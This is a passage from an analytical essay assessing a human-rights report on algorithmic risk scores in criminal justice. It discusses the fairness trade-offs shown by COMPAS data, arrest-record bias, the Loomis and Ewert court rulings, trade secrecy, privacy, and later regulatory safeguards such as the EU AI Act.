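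Raso and colleagues cite a related 2016 theorem by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, which concerns the scores themselves rather than a cut-off. It involves three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group who are given a 30% risk reoffend. The second is that people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool predicts perfectly. Neither is close to true in Broward County, where the base rates are 12 points apart and COMPAS is wrong about roughly one person in three.

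The report concludes from this that it may be "well-nigh impossible" to design an algorithm that is fair in every sense. That is right, but the problem isn't limited to algorithms. Chouldechova's identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any division of people into higher and lower risk, including one that a judge makes without a computer. If Broward County stopped using COMPAS, its judges would face the same conflict, but there would be no table of risk scores and outcomes to show it.

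The choice of measure matters because unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal punishment. Chouldechova considered a rule that gives everyone with a higher-risk score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the racial gap in the average penalty is then the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the maximum were ten months in jail and the minimum were no jail time, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than their white counterparts. This is an illustration, not an estimate for Broward County, because judges do not follow scores so mechanically.

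### Arrests are not crimes

All of these rates count arrests, and Raso and colleagues separately worry that arrest records reflect where police look for crime, which could undermine both sides' figures. Chouldechova noted that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the latest federal figures she had. Some people in the "no new arrest" rows must therefore have committed crimes, and if police catch offenders of one race more often, comparisons between the races may be misleading.

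If 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods have higher-risk scores and police later arrest 60 in each, the predictive value is 60% in both, so the tool passes Northpointe's test. But if police catch four in five reoffenders in the first neighbourhood, which they patrol heavily, and two in three in the second, then 75 people reoffended in the first and 90 in the second. People with the same score reoffended less often in the heavily policed neighbourhood, but no one could tell this from the arrest data.

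Two papers from 2026 suggest that this worry is justified. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* cites several studies showing that the chance of police learning about a crime varies significantly with race, sex and age. It also cites work by Zilka and colleagues (2023) showing that using arrests as a stand-in for crime can worsen racial bias in tools that predict reoffending. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* uses the COMPAS data to estimate the gap in recorded recidivism between otherwise similar Black and white people at 12.42% to 19.01%, depending on the method. It calls this a strong but not conclusive sign of racial bias in arrests. The caution is sensible, since people with similar records can still differ in ways that affect their behaviour.

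Flores and colleagues accept that different rearrest rates reflect the criminal justice system as well as defendants' behaviour, but say this isn't bias in the test. That is defensible as a point about testing, but a defendant whose score is too high because police patrol his street more often is no better off if the fault lies in the records rather than the formula.

This problem affects the New York simulation less, because missed court dates depend much less on where police patrol. COMPAS has a separate score for missed court dates, but ProPublica did not analyse it.

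### Whether "indeterminate" was the right verdict

Article 7 of the Universal Declaration entitles everyone to equal protection of the law without discrimination, and Article 2 lists race and sex among the grounds on which people may not be denied their rights. Neither article specifies whether a court should equalise error rates or predictive values. That question is partly a choice between two ideas of equality, which more data from Broward County cannot settle, although Raso and colleagues write as though better evidence eventually would.

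Atkinson and Casagrande (2026), in *Efficiency vs. Equity*, reviewed 56 studies of risk assessment in the US adult justice system and found that 79% concluded that AI can or does contribute to bias. This is weaker evidence for a negative verdict than it may seem, because the figure combines studies that found AI does contribute to bias with studies that found only that it can. Atkinson and Casagrande also warn that the result relies heavily on a few real-world datasets, above all the one from Broward County, and dozens of papers about the same few thousand defendants don't confirm it independently. They add that a tool may seem to introduce bias when it is really reinforcing existing bias, and the report's two-step method counts only what AI adds.

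That method is the best reason to accept "indeterminate". ProPublica measured the errors in the scores, but not which defendants the judges jailed or whom they would have jailed without COMPAS. If judges alone would have wrongly jailed Black defendants at three times the white rate, a tool with a ratio of two could have improved matters. If they would have wrongly jailed both groups at the same rate, COMPAS could have done serious harm. The Dane County trial did compare decisions made with and without a tool, but the tool was not COMPAS. The verdict on race was right in 2018 and still is, although the disparity in COMPAS's errors is much better established than "indeterminate" suggests.

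The case is clearer for women, but Raso and colleagues mention only ethnic minorities and people with mental illness here. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. In Flores and colleagues' own model, a woman's odds of a new arrest were also lower, at about 0.6 times those of a man of the same age and score. The score therefore overstates women's risk by the standard Northpointe used to defend itself against the charge of racial bias. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

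## Two court rulings, fair trial and privacy

Raso and colleagues are more confident about how risk scores affect fair trials than about how they affect equality. They expect secret or inexplicable scores to harm the right to a fair hearing (Article 10) and the right to a defence (Article 11). Two supreme courts had ruled on risk scores by the time the report was published. The report discusses the Canadian ruling in its chapter on criminal justice, but the Wisconsin ruling, which is about a secret formula, appears only in a later footnote.

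### Loomis and the secret formula

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk on all three of the tool's scales. The report included a warning that the scores should not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor cited them. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

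Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret, and that a score calculated from group data denied him an individualized sentence. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously rejected all three arguments.

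Loomis based his secrecy argument on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence partly based on information that the defendant had no chance to deny or explain. The Wisconsin court thought Loomis was better off because he had the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including 12 earlier arrests, and could have pointed out any mistakes. But this only let him check the inputs. If he had proved that he had 11 arrests instead of 12, neither he nor the judge could have worked out whether his score should fall. The court also noted that the judge had seen the same copy of the assessment as Loomis, but that only means the judge did not know the formula either.

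Secrecy also affected the argument about sex. Loomis said COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court did not settle this, but held that taking sex into account makes the scores more accurate. That is doubtful as a general rule, since COMPAS overstated women's risk in Broward County. The court also agreed that COMPAS, which relies on group data, identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, but thought a judge who weighs the score with other facts still gives an individualized sentence.

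The court therefore let judges consider COMPAS, within limits. They may not use a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with COMPAS scores must list these limits and warn the judge that:

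- the company has kept secret how it weighs facts and calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- COMPAS compares offenders with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

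A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful with a score but not how much to discount it. The limits are also hard to apply, because a judge may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison but may treat it as a relevant factor in diverting a low-risk offender from prison, which is much the same decision.

Loomis lost partly because the sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The supreme court concluded that he had given the scores "little or no weight". That may be true, since Loomis had a long record, but the judge had listed the scores among his reasons at sentencing, and a defendant can hardly disprove such an assurance. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. But a score is useful at sentencing only if it sometimes changes the sentence, and when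 it makes a sentence harsher, the defendant serves more time because of a formula he can't examine.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Abrahamson wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get," but over her dissent it had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief about the tool.

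In October 2016, Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. In May 2017, the federal government filed a brief at the court's invitation, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* page. The court refused to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without the court deciding whether it was right. Raso and colleagues note that the refusal was widely criticised.

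### Ewert and the untested tools

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. In 2000 he began complaining about the tools the federal prison service used to assess him. By the time of his trial he was challenging a psychopathy checklist and four tools for predicting violent or sexual reoffending. Their makers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and he argued that no research showed they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The service had considered results from some of the tools when it decided on his security level, temporary absences and whether to recommend parole.

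Ewert's expert witness, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought the tools were probably less reliable for Indigenous prisoners but could not say whether the bias was small and tolerable or serious. This uncertainty was enough for Ewert to win under an ordinary statute but not under the constitution.

The statute requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this was only a duty to keep accurate records. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed by seven votes to two. The majority held that a risk score is information about an offender, and that Ewert had to show that the service had not taken reasonable steps to check his scores, not that the scores were wrong. The service had known about the concern since 2000 and had told him in 2005 that it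 was reviewing its tools, but had done no research to confirm that these five were valid for Indigenous prisoners. To keep using them, it now had to do that research.

All nine judges rejected Ewert's claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. To prove that the tools violated his right to liberty, he had to show that using them on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the aim of predicting risk. A biased tool can still predict something, so Hart's evidence was not enough. The equality claim failed because Ewert had no evidence that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The court's declaration that the service had broken the law did not overturn any of the decisions about him, which he would have to challenge in new proceedings.

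Wisconsin had a similar gap in its evidence, since nobody had validated COMPAS there. Its court told judges about the gap. The Canadian court did better by telling the prison service to fill the gap, because a prisoner cannot run a validation study. But the Canadian ruling depended on a statute about accuracy, and Loomis had no equivalent.

*Ewert* also supports the report's verdict on AI less than it may seem to. Raso and colleagues discuss the case under the older tools, so by their own method it counts against the baseline. Ewert also did not complain that the formulas were secret.

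### Trade secrets and machine learning

Tools that are secret and tools that are too complex to explain need different remedies. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), which the report cites, Rebecca Wexler argued that companies should not be able to withhold evidence from criminal defendants as a trade secret, because a judge can order the defence to keep it confidential. A state could also refuse to buy any tool with a secret formula. Neither step would help much with a program made of hundreds of decision trees, because the defence could have all the code and still be unable to explain a score.

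In practice, trade secrecy matters more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk assessment tools in use appear to rely on older statistical methods, and the only deployed machine learning tool they could identify was the Pennsylvania parole board's. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it does little more than add up weighted facts. A defendant could follow such a formula if Northpointe published it. For example, if a tool gave two points for a pending charge and one for each missed court date, a defendant with one of each could check that his total was three. He could also argue that the missed date shouldn't count because he was in hospital.

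Courts that insist on a readable formula may not lose much accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, possibly because most tools use only a few simple facts about each person. But the possible gains in liberty that the report describes come from the New York simulation, which used machine learning, a different kind of program from the one that Loomis could not examine. A court that bought a program like New York's to get those gains would make its risk scores harder to explain.

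Open tools answer only part of the objection. The designers of the PSA seem to have estimated its weights with a standard statistical method and rounded them to make scoring easy, so a defendant can check the result by hand. But a published formula can be unreliable for some groups, as Ewert feared. Jenna Burrell (2016), whose article is on the report's reading list, writes that algorithms are also opaque to people without technical training, so Justice Abrahamson's colleagues might have struggled to understand even the full formula.

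Here too, risk tools should be compared with judges deciding without them. Nobody can inspect a judge's intuition, but a judge has to give reasons, which the defence can challenge and a higher court can review. A secret score adds a reason that neither can examine properly, so the negative verdict on the rights to a fair hearing and a defence is sound for tools like COMPAS. A simple, open tool might make a judge's reasoning easier to challenge.

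Article 11 also protects the presumption of innocence, which neither ruling tests, because both men had already been convicted. The presumption is more relevant to bail, where a score may help keep an unconvicted person in jail for something he might do. But judges jailed people based on such predictions before they had scores, and Raso and colleagues don't explain how software makes this worse.

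### Privacy

Only one sentence in the report's chart supports the negative mark for privacy (Article 12). Raso and his co-authors left privacy out of their case studies, so they never defend the mark for criminal justice.

According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (Today's General Counsel, 2016), the 137 questions in COMPAS cover criminal and parole history, age, employment, education, social life, community ties, drug use and beliefs. The answers come from the defendant's criminal file and an interview, which a person awaiting sentence may not feel free to refuse.

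A fuller analysis would first establish what courts already collected, since hand-scored questionnaires also covered people's private lives, and then whether each extra question improves the prediction enough to justify the intrusion. Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Zhang and colleagues in which a model using only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. If that is generally true, most of the 137 questions do little to make the risk score more accurate, although some help staff choose treatment or housing support.

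The analysis would also have to cover who can see the answers, how long they are kept and whether anyone uses them for other purposes. Tools that take their data from government databases spare people the interview, but they reuse information that people may have given for a different reason. The score is also personal data. The trial judge in Ewert's case wrote that it sticks with an offender "like a branding", a phrase repeated in a later judgment quoted on vLex's *Ewert v. Canada (Attorney General) et al* page. A COMPAS score could plausibly leave such a negative mark, but this is much less plausible for a PSA score, which uses only age and facts about a person's criminal history.

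### Due diligence and the duties of the state

Raso and colleagues propose that the essential first step be human rights due diligence, the continuing checks that companies are expected to carry out under the Guiding Principles. Governments could require or encourage companies to give outside reviewers access to training data and results.

The authors expect three difficulties. First, small, young companies often don't know they have this responsibility, and developers may be too far from the people affected to see how customers use a product. Second, the effects of a complex system are hard to predict before release. Third, it is unclear what would count as an effective remedy once the system has done harm. COMPAS illustrates the distance between developer and user. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that the developer of COMPAS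 said he had not designed it for sentencing. A careful check of its intended use in prisons and probation offices could therefore have missed what happened to Loomis.

Raso and his co-authors are more hopeful about courts in criminal justice than in other fields, because the law sets out defendants' rights in more detail than most other rights. This gives judges more specific standards for identifying a violation. Loomis also knew about his score and had a lawyer, whereas someone turned down for a loan may never suspect that an algorithm was involved. The authors add that courts will not always reach the right answer.

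The two rulings give this hope only modest support. Loomis relied on due process, the kind of detailed procedural right the authors had in mind, and lost. Ewert won under a statute about the accuracy of information, 18 years after his first complaint, but his constitutional claims failed.

The Guiding Principles are also a problem to use here because they make companies responsible for due diligence, while courts and prisons belong to the state. Raso and colleagues reply that states already have a binding duty under international law to respect human rights in their own conduct and to prevent companies from violating them. A state keeps this duty when it hands a public service to a private firm, and it must provide effective remedies. Raso and colleagues therefore want governments to create systems of accountability and redress for their own use of algorithms.

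That is a good answer in principle, but the authors don't specify what a court should demand before it adopts a tool. They do cite a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, for public agencies to assess an algorithm's impact before they buy it. Their other example, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, is less helpful. It gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but exempts authorities that process data to prosecute crimes or carry out sentences.

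### Later safeguards

The Partnership on AI's 2019 report on risk assessment tools was more specific and set ten minimum requirements. Among other things, outsiders must be able to examine a tool's design and training data, its predictions must be easy to interpret, and it must keep the records a defendant needs to contest a score. Jurisdictions must also monitor their tools after adopting them. These requirements would have helped both Loomis and Ewert but have no legal force.

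Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not apply in Wisconsin or Canada, and it does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the ban covers a tool like COMPAS, which combines a criminal record with questions about beliefs and social life.

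Other AI tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending count as high-risk under the Act. Their developers must meet standards for data quality, document how the tools work and make human oversight possible. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to tools that assess the risk of reoffending.
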